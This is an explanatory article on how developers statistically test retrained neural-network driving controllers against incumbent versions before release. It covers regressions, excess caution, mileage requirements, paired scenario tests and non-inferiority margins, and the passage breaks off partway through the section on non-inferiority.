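# Testing Changes to Learned Driving Controllers Before Release: Collision Evidence, Excess Caution and Grounds for Rejection

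## Learned driving controllers and the decision to release a fix

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a car entirely without a human driver under set conditions, such as on certain streets, up to a certain speed, and in any weather but snow. The software uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to locate other road users, predicts where they will go, and chooses how the car moves. The part that chooses how the car moves is the controller. Programmers can write it as a set of rules, but increasingly it is a neural network that has learned from data or by trial and error, called a learned driving controller.

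Developers often revise these controllers to add a new city or fix a failure found on the road. A change meant to remove a known failure is a candidate fix, and the version already in use is the incumbent. Deciding whether the candidate should replace the incumbent is not routine software maintenance, because a change to a learned controller usually affects other behavior besides the failure that prompted it.

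### What the controller does

Research papers tend to call the controller a policy, which *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) defines as a function from observations to actions. At each time step, the network receives an observation *s* and returns an action *a* = π(*s*). The car moves, the scene changes, and the cycle repeats. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) says the observation may include camera images, lidar and radar returns, the car's own speed and position, a map and a route. The action may be a steering and throttle command, but it is often a trajectory, a path with timings for the next few seconds.

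There are two main ways to train such a network. In imitation learning, developers adjust it until its output resembles what human drivers did in recorded traffic. According to Guan and colleagues, the weakness of this method is that a small deviation from the human path takes the car into situations that are rare in the recordings, where the network performs worse and its errors compound. In reinforcement learning, the network controls a simulated car and is adjusted using rewards and penalties for its actions, so its training includes the results of its own mistakes. Someone must decide what earns a reward and how heavily to penalise a near miss compared with a late arrival.

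The network is rarely the only software that determines how the car drives. In Waymo's driverless taxis, a network generates the trajectory and a separate layer of software checks it before the car follows it, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the checks cover physical limits and traffic law. A fix can therefore go into the network, the checks, or the models that supply the network with information.

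### Why a repair spreads

Suppose an ADS sometimes turns right across the path of a cyclist who is coming up on its inside. A hand-written controller might contain the rule that the car waits while a cyclist is within ten metres behind it. A programmer who finds ten metres too short changes the number to fifteen, and wherever there is no cyclist behind a turning car the program executes the same instructions as before. (Even this change has some reach, since a car that waits longer at one corner meets different traffic at the next.)

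A neural network has no single line of code that can be edited to change one behaviour. Its behaviour comes from a very large number of numerical weights, most of which take part in every decision. Retraining adjusts them together to lower the average error over the training examples, so examples of patient right turns may also make the car patient at left turns, or next to a bicycle chained to a railing. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, calls this property "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and applies it to the choice of training data and the learning settings as well as to the inputs. The paper attributes it to the fact that developers use machine learning when they cannot write down the desired behaviour. Without a written specification, nothing defines which behaviours a change must leave unaffected.

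Retraining can also erode a network's earlier abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Vision-language models are networks that learn from both images and text. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) treats forgetting as a hazard when developers retrain these models for driving, because the new training can erode the broad knowledge that made them attractive. Developers can mix old examples into the new training data, or freeze most of the weights and train a small addition, but neither measure guarantees that the old behaviour survives.

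Problems can also start outside the controller. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) considers systems in which one learned model feeds another, such as a distance model whose estimates a pedestrian detector uses. It defines a self-defeating improvement as a change that makes the first model better by its own measure but makes a later model worse, even after developers retrain the later model to suit the change. One cause is that the first model's measure does not match what the later model needs. If engineers score the distance model by its average error over the whole image, a new version can improve on buildings and road surface while getting worse on the thin, nearby objects whose distances the detector needs.

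Sculley and colleagues point to a related problem, in which a model has adapted to an error in its input. For example, a distance model might place cyclists two metres too far away. A controller that learned from human drivers will have learned to brake at the inflated distance, and so brakes at the right moment. If engineers then correct the distance model without changing the controller, the car will brake two metres early for every cyclist.

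### From failure to release

The first step is to find the failure. Waymo uses a learned model called the Critic to search driving logs for poor behaviour. Riders and the public report other failures, such as those involving stopped school buses that led to one Waymo recall. Engineers then propose a cause. If a car turned in front of a cyclist, for example, the system may have failed to detect the cyclist, wrongly predicted that the cyclist would slow down, or predicted correctly and turned anyway. With a learned system, this diagnosis remains a hypothesis until a changed version behaves differently.

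In Waymo's account, developers next generate a better alternative for each flagged event and add it to the training data. They then run the new version in simulation, where the Critic checks whether the fault has gone. Simulation can cover millions of miles at low cost, but its results depend on how faithfully it represents cars and people. Closed-course tests, which stage hazards on private tracks, help check the simulated cars. Waymo (2020), an account of the company's safety methods, describes using these tests to confirm that a real vehicle brakes as hard as the simulated one.

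Road tests with a trained operator at the wheel expose the controller to real traffic, but the operator takes over when a situation looks dangerous, so the log does not show what the controller would have done next. Waymo uses counterfactual simulation to estimate what would probably have happened without the intervention. The result depends on a model of how other road users would have reacted.

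A review then weighs the evidence. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the twelve criteria that Waymo applies at this point. After approval, a company can release the new software to part of its fleet first and cap the miles driven. Monitoring continues after release, and Waymo keeps engineers on call who can take all or part of the fleet off the road. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, data from the road confirm or correct what the company predicted before release. Keeping exposure low in the early stages of a release protects the public, but it also means there are few failures to count.

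### Log replay and closed-loop simulation

Simulation can mean two quite different procedures. In log replay, a computer plays back a recorded drive, and the other road users follow their recorded paths. In the simplest form, called open-loop, the test car also stays on its recorded path. The controller proposes a trajectory at each moment, and a program measures how far it is from what the original driver did, but the proposal doesn't affect the playback. This method is fast and easy to repeat, but Guan and colleagues note that closeness to a recorded path often fails to capture whether the car avoids collisions, obeys the rules, makes progress or recovers from its own errors. For example, a trajectory ten centimetres from the human path can clip a kerb, while one three metres away can be an equally good way to drive.

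In closed-loop simulation, the controller's actions affect what it observes next. If it brakes, the car slows, and the next observation comes from the car's new position. Small errors can therefore build up as they would on the road.

An intermediate form of simulation lets the test car move freely while all other road users still follow the log. *DriveE2E* (2025) adopts it because the recorded movements are real and every version under test meets the same traffic. However, the other road users don't react to the test car. Suppose the incumbent made a right turn without stopping on the day of the recording, and the candidate stops to let a cyclist pass. The van behind keeps to its recorded path and hits the stopped car. The simulator records a collision that an attentive van driver would have avoided, and gives the more careful version a worse score as a result.

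Reactive traffic removes this artefact but adds a different uncertainty, because the simulation has to model how the van driver behaves. *DriveE2E* warns that such models can be unstable or unrealistic. A modelled driver who always brakes in time would hide the rear-end crashes that a hesitant car causes on real roads. Some simulations start from a log but use reactive traffic instead of log replay. Waymo, for example, re-runs old drives with new software and models how each of the other road users would have responded.

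### Three questions about a candidate

The candidate is meant to make the target failure rarer. Whether it does is usually the easiest question to answer, because engineers know what to look for and can collect many similar scenes.

Have other failures become commoner? A regression is a failure that the candidate has and the incumbent did not, and nobody can list the possible ones beforehand. The practical approach is to run both versions through the same large set of scenarios and look at each scenario in turn. Suppose that in 1,000 scenarios the incumbent fails 50 and the candidate fails 40. The totals suggest a modest improvement. They would be the same if the candidate had repaired 10 scenarios and broken none, or repaired 30 and broken 20. The scenarios in which one version fails and the other does not are the discordant pairs, and here they number 10 in one case and 50 in the other.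 *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on updating image classifiers, calls a change from right to wrong a negative flip and defines the negative flip rate as

NFR = (number of cases the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong) ÷ (number of all cases).

The fix broke 20 of the 1,000 scenarios, or 2%. Whether 30 repairs justify 20 new failures depends on what was repaired and what now fails. If the fix corrects late indicator signals but makes the controller miss pedestrians, the lower total number of failures is no reason to release it.

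Has the car become needlessly cautious? An ADS that never turns right when it detects a bicycle will avoid cutting across cyclists, but it will also block junctions, provoke risky overtaking and fail to deliver its passengers. For this reason, Waymo measures trip completion alongside crashes and compliance with traffic rules. Excess caution can be measured as impeded progress, which means that the vehicle needlessly stops, slows or becomes stranded. If testers don't count these events, a candidate can succeed on the other two questions by driving less.

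### Counting failures

In an invented example, the incumbent and the candidate each drive 100,000 miles on the same streets. The car cuts across a cyclist 20 times under the incumbent and 12 times under the candidate. Exposure is the amount of driving over which one counts failures, here 100,000 miles for each version. The failure rate is failures divided by exposure, so 0.20 per thousand miles for the incumbent and 0.12 for the candidate. Exposure can also be measured in hours or encounters. Right turns with a cyclist alongside would be a better unit here, because the candidate may simply have met fewer cyclists.

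The observed rate fell by 40%, but luck could have produced some or all of the fall. The null hypothesis is the assumption that a particular effect is zero, here that the two versions have the same true failure rate. If they do, and the failures occur independently, each of the 32 failures was equally likely to happen under either version, like 32 tosses of a fair coin. The probability of a split of 12 to 20, or a more lopsided one in either direction, is then about 0.22. This is the p-value, which Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, define as the probability of a result at least as far from the prediction as the observed one, if every assumption behind the calculation were correct. By convention, analysts call a result statistically significant when the p-value is at or below a cut-off fixed in advance, usually 0.05.

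A p-value of 0.22 does not mean that the fix has a 22% chance of being useless. The calculation assumes that the fix does nothing, so it cannot also give the probability that the fix does nothing. Greenland and colleagues also stress that a p-value tests all the assumptions behind the calculation together. If the candidate had been driven in winter, when fewer bicycles were on the road, a tiny p-value might reflect the season rather than the fix. An engineer who checks forty other kinds of failure at a cut-off of 0.05 should also expect up to two significant differences even if the versions are identical.

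A confidence interval is more informative than the test result alone because it contains all the effect sizes that the test would not reject. The candidate's observed failure rate is 0.6 times the incumbent's, with a 95% interval from about 0.27 to 1.29. The data are therefore compatible with a fix that removes nearly three quarters of these failures or with one that makes them about 29% more common. Over many valid studies, 95% of such intervals would contain the true value.

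Power is the probability that a test detects an improvement of a stated size if it exists. If the fix cuts the failure rate by 40%, two runs of 100,000 miles would give a significant result a little less than one time in four. Power increases with the number of miles driven and with how often the failure occurs.

These quantities matter because a company can err by releasing a change that does not help or does harm (false acceptance) or by rejecting one that would have helped (false rejection). In this example, a company that releases a fix only if it shows a significant improvement would seldom accept a useless one, but more than three-quarters of the time it would reject a fix that prevents 40% of failures. If it instead releases any fix that is not significantly worse, it will rarely reject a good one but will release many useless ones and some harmful ones.

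### Better than what?

The tests so far compare the candidate with the incumbent. Another kind of test compares the candidate with a fixed safety target and need not include the incumbent. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes one such test, in which the software under review drives through a set of simulated conflicts, the simulator records collisions and serious injuries, and analysts compare the combined result with acceptance criteria.

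A test against a fixed target and a comparison with the incumbent can disagree. If the target is 25 cyclist failures per 100,000 miles, a candidate with a true rate of 20 passes, even if the incumbent's rate is 12 and the release would make the streets more dangerous. If the target is 10, a candidate that lowers the rate from 20 to 12 fails, though rejecting it leaves the worse version on the road unless the company also takes the cars out of service. A company can use a fixed target to judge whether a car is fit to drive, but a change can meet that target while losing some of the safety margin that earlier versions had gained.

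Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualDrive*, compare an update with the version in service, asking whether it performs better and which scenarios it fails that the earlier version passed. They allow three verdicts: better, no detectable change, and worse. The invented fix, with its interval from 0.27 to 1.29, falls under "no detectable change", and Li and colleagues caution that this verdict does not establish that two versions are equal. A company's acceptance rule determines whether such a result leads to release, rejection or more testing. The company has to set that rule before the results come in, or the people who built the fix can choose whichever reading favours it.

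## How much driving it takes to show that one version is safer

In the invented comparison above, the candidate cut across a cyclist 12 times in 100,000 miles and the incumbent 20 times, which was not enough to show which version was safer. More driving would have helped, and the amount needed depends on how often the failure occurs. A comparison based on common scrapes takes a few weeks of fleet time, while one based on fatal crashes takes longer than a person's career.

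### A record with no failures

The simplest calculation involves one version, a target rate and a clean record. Suppose that failures occur independently, at a constant rate of λ per mile. The number of failures in *n* miles then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of counts of rare, independent events, and the probability of seeing none is e^(−λn). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs enough miles that a car failing at rate λ would have had only a 5% chance of getting through them cleanly:

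e^(−λn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20) ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a much-cited RAND Corporation study, applies this bound to human driving in the United States, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. The bound is three divided by that rate, or about 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to drive that far. The bound is much lower for more common events, at 3.9 million miles for the human rate of reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) and 1.6 million miles for the human rate of reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles).

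Fleets have grown since then. Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it could cover 275 million miles in about sixteen months. But the software would have to stay the same throughout, and those months would have to pass without a death in a crash involving one of the cars. The roughly 220 million miles that Waymo had logged without a human driver by March 2026 were spread across many successive versions of the software.

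The factor of 3 comes from choosing 95% confidence. At 99%, the factor rises to 4.6 and the required distance to 422 million miles. At 50%, they fall to 0.69 and 64 million miles. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for components.

A version that is safer than the target can easily fail a test that allows no failures. A version twice as safe will have 1.5 failures on average over 3 ÷ λ miles, so its chance of having none is e^(−1.5), or 22%. Even a version ten times as safe passes only 74% of the time.

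After a failure, the tester can't simply drive on until the average looks better. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, work through the rule as it appears in ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise even when no part has broken. One failure ends the test, and a new one has to begin. Extending the old test would give a substandard car a second chance to pass by luck, so the 5% error rate would no longer hold. A tester who decides beforehand to tolerate one failure needs 4.7 ÷ λ miles instead of 3 ÷ λ. (Sequential tests, which belong to the next section, allow for looking at the results along the way.)

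The larger problem for someone judging a change is that this test compares a controller with a fixed target, not with the version it would replace.

### Comparing two failure rates

If both versions drive the same distance and the incumbent has an average of μ failures, the candidate has an average of *r*μ, where *r* is the ratio of the candidate's failure rate to the incumbent's. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so the incumbent's count minus the candidate's has a mean of (1 − *r*)μ and a standard deviation of √((1 + *r*)μ).

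A one-sided test at 5% declares an improvement when the observed difference exceeds 1.645 standard deviations. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, the expected difference has to lie another 0.842 standard deviations beyond that threshold. Setting the expected difference equal to the sum gives

(1 − r)μ = (1.645 + 0.842) × √((1 + r)μ), so μ = 6.18 × (1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)².

If the fix halves the failure rate (*r* = 0.5), μ is 37, but if it cuts the rate by only a fifth (*r* = 0.8), μ is 278. Small gains take so much driving to prove because the formula for μ divides by the square of the improvement. The observed cut in the cyclist example was 40%, which needs a μ of 62. At the incumbent's rate of 0.20 failures per thousand miles, each version would have had to drive about 310,000 miles, three times as far as it did.

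The split of failures between the two versions provides a check on this result. If the candidate halves the failure rate, the two versions together have about 56 failures. If they were equally safe, each failure would be equally likely to come from either version, and the candidate would have 21 or fewer only about 4% of the time. If the candidate really fails half as often, each failure has a one-in-three chance of being the candidate's, and the probability of 21 or fewer is 79%, close to the intended 80%. The same check on the 20% cut also gives a power of about 80%.

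Converting a number of failures into miles of driving requires the current version's failure rate. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), an insurance paper, counts 648 Waymo crashes reported to the US road-safety regulator from June 2025 to April 2026 in four cities. It estimates that Waymo's cars drove about 116 million miles there in that time, by interpolating between the company's published totals. The rate is therefore about 5.6 crashes per million miles, most of them probably minor. The table compares this rate with the human rates from Kalra and Paddock.

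| Event counted | Incumbent's rate | Miles per version to show a halving | Miles per version to show a 20% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported Waymo crash | 5.6 per million miles | 6.6 million | 50 million |
| Reported injury, human rate | 77 per 100 million miles | 48 million | 361 million |
| Death, human rate | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 3.4 billion | 25.5 billion |

A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, half on each version, would need a little over three weeks to show that one version has half as many reported crashes as the other, and about six months to show that it has 20% fewer. It would need 33 years to show that one version has half as many deaths, and longer if the ADS kills less often than human drivers do, because there would be fewer deaths to count.

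These figures are larger than the best-known one in Kalra and Paddock, which is 11 billion miles to show a 20% reduction in the death rate with the same error rate and power. Their calculation treats the human death rate as a known constant, so only the automated cars' rate is subject to chance variation. They point out that a test with two uncertain rates would need more miles. To show a 20% reduction, each of the two versions would have to drive 2.25 times as many.

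The figure of 6.6 million miles is also too low for most fixes, because most crashes have little to do with the fault being repaired. Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025), in *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, read the reports of 21 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in San Francisco and judged the Waymo car to be at fault in only five. In most of the 21, another vehicle had hit the Waymo car while it stood in traffic. If the at-fault share is still five in 21 and a fix halves the at-fault crashes, total crashes fall by only 12%, and showing that would take about 147 million miles per version. Counting only the at-fault crashes reduces this to 28 million.

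So it is better to count only the narrow kind of failure that the fix addresses. But someone has to decide which crashes qualify, and Jäger and colleagues found this difficult with reports that often left out the speeds. A narrow count also misses regressions, such as crashes in which the candidate stops needlessly and is hit from behind.

### Running both versions through the same scenarios

Two versions never meet the same traffic on the road, so some of the difference between their collision counts comes from one version having faced harder situations, such as more encounters with unpredictable cyclists. In simulation, both can face the same *N* scenarios, and the analyst can compare them one scenario at a time.

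Only the discordant pairs, the scenarios that one version passes and the other fails, show which version is better. A scenario that both versions fail adds one to each total, so it does not change the difference, and a scenario that both pass adds nothing to either. With *b* repairs and *c* regressions among N scenarios, the difference in failure rates is therefore (b − c) ÷ N.

If the versions are equally good overall, a discordant pair is as likely to be a repair as a regression, so the number of repairs behaves like the number of heads in *b* + *c* tosses of a fair coin. McNemar's test compares the observed number of repairs with this distribution. For larger counts, analysts can use the approximation z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c) and compare z with 1.645.

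In the earlier example of 1,000 scenarios, the incumbent fails 50 and the candidate fails 40. If these totals came from separate sets of scenarios, the one-sided p-value would be about 0.14. If the paired results contain 10 repairs and no regressions, the evidence is strong, because the probability of ten heads in ten tosses is about 0.001. If they contain 30 repairs and 20 regressions, the evidence is weak, because the probability of 30 or more heads in 50 tosses is about 0.10.

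The number of runs needed to detect this improvement, from 5% failures to 4%, varies in the same way. With a one-sided error of 5% and 80% power:

| Design | Discordant pairs per 1,000 scenarios | Scenarios per version |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scenarios for each version | not available | 5,300 |
| Same scenarios, much changed behaviour | 30 repairs, 20 regressions | 3,100 |
| Same scenarios, repairs only | 10 repairs, no regressions | 670 |

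In the last row, five repairs without a regression are enough for significance, because if repairs and regressions were equally likely, the chance that all five would be repairs is 1 in 32. Pairing saves the most driving when the two versions agree on nearly every scenario, as a lightly retrained controller and its predecessor often will. If the retrained controller's failures are unrelated to the old ones, there are nearly as many discordant pairs as failures, and pairing saves almost no driving.

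If the simulator uses random numbers to move the other road users, a version may pass a scenario on one run and fail it on the next, and the analyst will record a repair or a regression where nothing has changed. Running the incumbent twice on the same scenarios shows how many discordant pairs this noise produces. The coin-toss calculation also assumes that scenarios are independent. Fifty variations on one right turn, each with the cyclist half a metre further back, may all change from pass to fail together, or from fail to pass, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to fifty. A later section covers how closely simulated failures match real ones.

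### Weighting scenarios by how often they occur

McNemar's test gives every scenario the same weight, but a test suite usually contains far more dangerous moments than a normal week of driving. A version that scores better on the suite may therefore not be safer on the road.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, propose a measure that makes the connection. The probability of failure per scenario is the chance that the car fails in a scenario drawn at random, with the frequencies of real driving. If engineers divide the scenarios into classes, it equals

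θ = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ,

where wᵢ is the share of real driving that falls in class *i* and pᵢ is the probability of failure within that class.

In an invented example, ordinary lane-following makes up 90% of real scenarios, junctions 9%, and right turns beside a cyclist 1%. The incumbent fails in 0.01%, 0.1% and 5% of them, respectively. The candidate cuts cyclist failures from 5% to 2% and leaves junction failures unchanged, but raises lane-following failures from 0.01% to 0.05%. On a suite with equal numbers from each class, average failures fall by 58%. Weighted by real frequency, the probability of failure rises from 0.068% to 0.074%, so the release would make driving slightly worse. A few thousand runs would be too few to detect the harmful change, which adds only four failures per 10,000 lane-following scenarios.

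If testers draw the scenarios at their real frequencies, the zero-failure bound still applies, with scenarios in place of miles, and 3 ÷ θ clean runs support a claim that the probability of failure is below θ. If they draw more from the dangerous classes, they need the weights to correct for it. The weights are hard to estimate and shift as roads change, and Zhao and his co-authors list both difficulties among the open problems.

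The same paper compares this kind of testing with simply accumulating miles as a way to find faults, and neither is always better. If 10,000 tests are spread evenly over 100 classes and only one class contains a fault, that class gets 100 tests. If it makes up 0.1% of real driving, tests drawn at real frequencies would reach it only 10 times, so the even spread is more likely to find the fault. If it makes up 10%, they would reach it 1,000 times and be more likely to find the fault. The model used for this comparison assumes that a repair removes a fault without introducing a new one. That is reasonable for comparing search methods, but it rules out regressions, so the model can't help decide whether a retrained controller should replace its predecessor.

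### Near misses and hard braking

Counting events milder than crashes also yields more failures from the same driving. Traffic researchers call these events surrogates. Common ones are hard braking and a short time-to-collision. Time-to-collision is the number of seconds until impact if both road users keep their speed and direction. If near misses are 100 times as frequent as crashes, observing 278 of them takes a hundredth of the driving needed to observe 278 crashes, or half a million miles instead of the 50 million in the table.

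The saving is real only if fewer near misses mean fewer crashes. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) repeats two conditions from earlier research on near-crashes. A surrogate, such as a near miss, should have similar causes to a crash, and the frequencies of the two should be strongly correlated. The study, led by Google Research, tested the correlation by comparing hard braking by Android Auto users with ten years of police-reported crashes on road segments in California and Virginia. Hard braking occurred on 18 times as many segments as crashes did. Segments with more hard braking also had more crashes, after the model accounted for road type, ramps and number of lanes.

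The link between hard braking and crashes was much stronger in Virginia than in California. The coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the logarithms are natural, a road with half as much hard braking would have about 15% fewer crashes in Virginia and about 1% fewer in California. With so many road segments, both results are statistically significant, but nobody could predict the drop in crashes from a drop in hard braking without knowing which coefficient applied. Li and co-authors suggest that local traffic, roads and driving habits may explain the difference.

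The study also compares places, and its drivers are human. The crash rate is the rate of near misses multiplied by the probability that a near miss turns into a crash, so comparing two versions of a controller by their near misses requires that probability to be the same for both. A software change can easily alter it. A candidate that brakes more gently will have fewer hard-braking events, but it may hit more of the cyclists for whom the incumbent braked hard. A candidate trained with a penalty for hard braking is especially suspect, because the training acts directly on the events being counted.

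Analysts use extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, to estimate that second factor from the near misses themselves. They record the closest approach in each encounter, fit a curve to the most dangerous end of the distribution, and extend the curve to the point of contact. The review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes this as the step missing from near-miss counts, since counting encounters below some threshold doesn't show how likely a crash is. One study it covers estimated crash risk from time-to-collision measured by automated cars on six networks of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

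The method is weakest where it extrapolates beyond the data. Betschinske and colleagues judge that the threats to its validity range from slight to severe, depending on how it is applied. It works best when crashes are extreme cases of behavior already in the data, as with a car that follows others a little too closely. But if the ADS leaves a wide margin around every cyclist it detects and occasionally fails to detect one, the recorded margins would all look wide, and no curve fitted to them would predict the collision.

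### Whether the old version's record counts

All the figures so far assume that a new version starts with no driving record. Simon Burton, an engineer at Bosch, calculated in the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020) that it takes 11.6 million kilometres without a collision to show, with 95% confidence, that a system matches a German average of one collision per 3.85 million kilometres. He held that every change to the driving function or its surroundings means starting again.

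Brad Templeton, a writer on self-driving cars, had argued otherwise in *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* (2017), a reply to popular readings of the RAND study. Successive revisions are very similar, he wrote, so the testing of the predecessor matters. It had better matter, because new software arrives long before any fixed version can drive hundreds of millions of miles. He also thought that the RAND study set the wrong goal. A company needs to find it unlikely that the car is much worse than the target, and need not prove that it is better. (Non-inferiority tests, in the next section, turn this into a procedure.)

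A network that retraining has barely altered can still fail where the previous version did not, which is a problem for Templeton's argument from similarity. Betschinske and colleagues make the same objection to a provision in ISO 21448 that lets developers use evidence from earlier vehicle programmes. Even small changes in a system's structure or function can change its behaviour considerably, and there is no standard method for deciding how much that evidence still counts.

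Bayesian statistics lets an assessor give the old version's record some weight when judging the new one. The assessor starts with a prior distribution, which states how probable each possible failure rate is before the test, and updates it with the results. But few people could honestly write down a full distribution for two versions and the relation between them. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) ask only for statements of confidence, such as 99% confidence that the old system fails on no more than 1 in 1,000 occasions when it has to act, and 90% confidence that the new system is no worse than the old. Many prior distributions fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic conclusion.

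With those numbers and no tests of the new system, its expected probability of failure is 11%, because the method assigns all the assessor's doubt, up to 10% about the new system and 1% about the old one, to a new system that fails every time. Ten successful tests make such a system very unlikely, and the figure drops to 0.5%. After 1,000 successful tests it is 0.104%. It never falls below 0.1%, however many tests follow, because the assessor's statements allow both systems to have a failure probability of exactly 0.1%. To get below that, the assessor needs to make a stronger statement about the old system, such as giving some probability that it has no faults.

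An assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one might take the old system's distribution as the prior for the new one and update it as usual. Littlewood and colleagues prove that this is optimistic, although it seems cautious. In one of their examples, after 100,000 successful tests, the usual update gives an expected failure probability of about 0.9 in 100,000, while the worst case consistent with the assessor's beliefs is 2.6 in 100,000.

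Even if a new system is no worse than the old one, it can be harder to show that it is excellent. For example, the old system might have been either excellent or terrible, with the new one excellent in the first case and mediocre in the second. The new one is no worse in either case. But a terrible system soon fails a test, while a mediocre one can pass many, so a run of successes is weaker evidence that the new system is excellent than it would have been for the old one.

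Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the same approach to road miles. Version A has driven 69 million miles without a death. The assessor was already 90% confident, before any road test, that A was a hundred times safer than human drivers, and with that belief 69 million miles are enough to claim at 95% confidence that A is at least as safe as they are. Version B then replaces it. How far B must drive without a death, to support the same claim, depends on the assessor's confidence that B is no worse than A:

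| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles needed by B |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

Burton and Templeton could both find support in these results. If it is nearly certain that the update did not make B less safe than A, A's record provides most of the evidence needed for B. If there is a one-in-five chance that it did, B needs more than twice the miles that A needed. Past a certain point, more clean miles for A even increase the number B needs, because they make it likelier that A is nearly perfect, and the remaining doubt is then mostly about whether the update made B worse.

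All the figures in the table depend on the assessor's initial confidence in A. An assessor who began with 10% confidence would have needed 476 million miles from A alone, compared with 275 million under the RAND method. Zhao and Salako's group suggest that strong prior confidence could come from simple safety monitors that don't use machine learning, since engineers can verify those by conventional means. Similarly, if a fix retrains the network but leaves a separate layer of checks unchanged, that layer can justify some confidence that the new version is no worse, at least for the failures it can catch.

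The remaining confidence also needs a basis. For ordinary bug fixes, Littlewood and colleagues propose 50% as a cautious figure, because programmers succeed more often than they make things worse. A company that had kept the results of its past candidates could check whether this holds for retraining by counting how many of the candidates its engineers expected to be improvements turned out to be no worse.

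Some of the data from earlier versions can be reused without any such judgement. Betschinske and colleagues describe splitting a failure rate into how often the triggering situation occurs and the probability of failing in that situation. How often a cyclist is alongside at a right turn depends mostly on the streets, so miles driven by every earlier version help to measure it. Only the probability of failing has to be measured again for the candidate.

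Suppose the cars in the cyclist example meet such a turn once every 50 miles. The 310,000 miles that each version needed then amount to 6,200 turns, which a company can stage or simulate without waiting for them to occur. However, a controller influences how often it gets into such situations. A candidate that hangs back before the junction will have cyclists alongside it either less or more often than the incumbent did, and the frequency measured with the incumbent will be wrong by that difference.

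## When a test shows no improvement

A candidate may show no improvement because it does not work, or because the test was too small to detect the improvement. These cases require different decisions, but a result of "not significant" does not distinguish between them.

### A small and a large test of the same fix

In the invented comparison, the incumbent had 20 cyclist failures and the candidate had 12, over 100,000 miles each. The candidate's failure rate was 0.6 times the incumbent's, with a 95% interval from 0.27 to 1.29. Suppose the company then drives each version for a million miles and counts 200 failures for the incumbent and 196 for the candidate. The ratio is now 0.98, with an interval from about 0.80 to 1.19.

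Neither result is significant. Suppose the engineers had expected the fix to remove 40% of these failures, which would give a ratio of 0.6. The small test would miss such a fix about three times in four, and 0.6 is in the middle of its interval. The large test would detect it more than 99% of the time, and its interval excludes 0.6. So only the large test gives evidence against the expected improvement.

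Evidence of that kind is always about an effect of a stated size. The large test does not rule out a fix that prevents 15% of failures, and no amount of driving could show that the effect is exactly zero. The engineers therefore need to write down, before the test, the gain they expect. Otherwise they can defend any failed fix by saying afterwards that they expected a smaller gain.

A real driving example comes from Wu (2026), in *From Proxy Learning to Driving Decisions*, which tested a learned planner on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned trajectories from 0 to 1 against recorded traffic that does not react. One retrained version beat its reference by 0.0091 on the first 512 scenes, with an interval entirely above zero. On 2,048 scenes the gain shrank to 0.0025 and the interval included zero. On all 12,146 scenes the new version scored 0.0007 lower than the reference, with an interval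 from −0.0025 to 0.0012. The full test doesn't show that the retraining did harm, but it does rule out a gain of the size that the first 512 scenes suggested. (The intervals treat scenes as independent, although many come from the same drives, so they are probably somewhat too narrow.)

### Superiority and non-inferiority

Let *D* be the incumbent's true failure rate minus the candidate's, so that a positive *D* means the candidate is better. The test yields an estimate D̂ with a standard error σ, and z = 1.645 for a one-sided error of 5%. A superiority test passes the candidate if

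D̂ − zσ > 0,

which means that even a pessimistic reading of the data has the candidate ahead. A non-inferiority test sets a margin ε, the largest worsening that the company will tolerate, and passes the candidate if

D̂ − zσ ≥ −ε.

In the small cyclist test, D̂ is 8 failures per 100,000 miles and σ is √(20 + 12), or 5.7, so the pessimistic reading is 8 − 9.3 = −1.3. The candidate fails the superiority test because this is below 0, but it passes the non-inferiority test with a margin of 4 failures per 100,000 miles because it is above −4. The same data can fail to show that a fix helps and still show that it doesn't do much harm, at least to cyclists.

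People often confuse non-inferiority with a third rule, which releases the candidate unless the test detects harm:

D̂ + zσ ≥ −ε.

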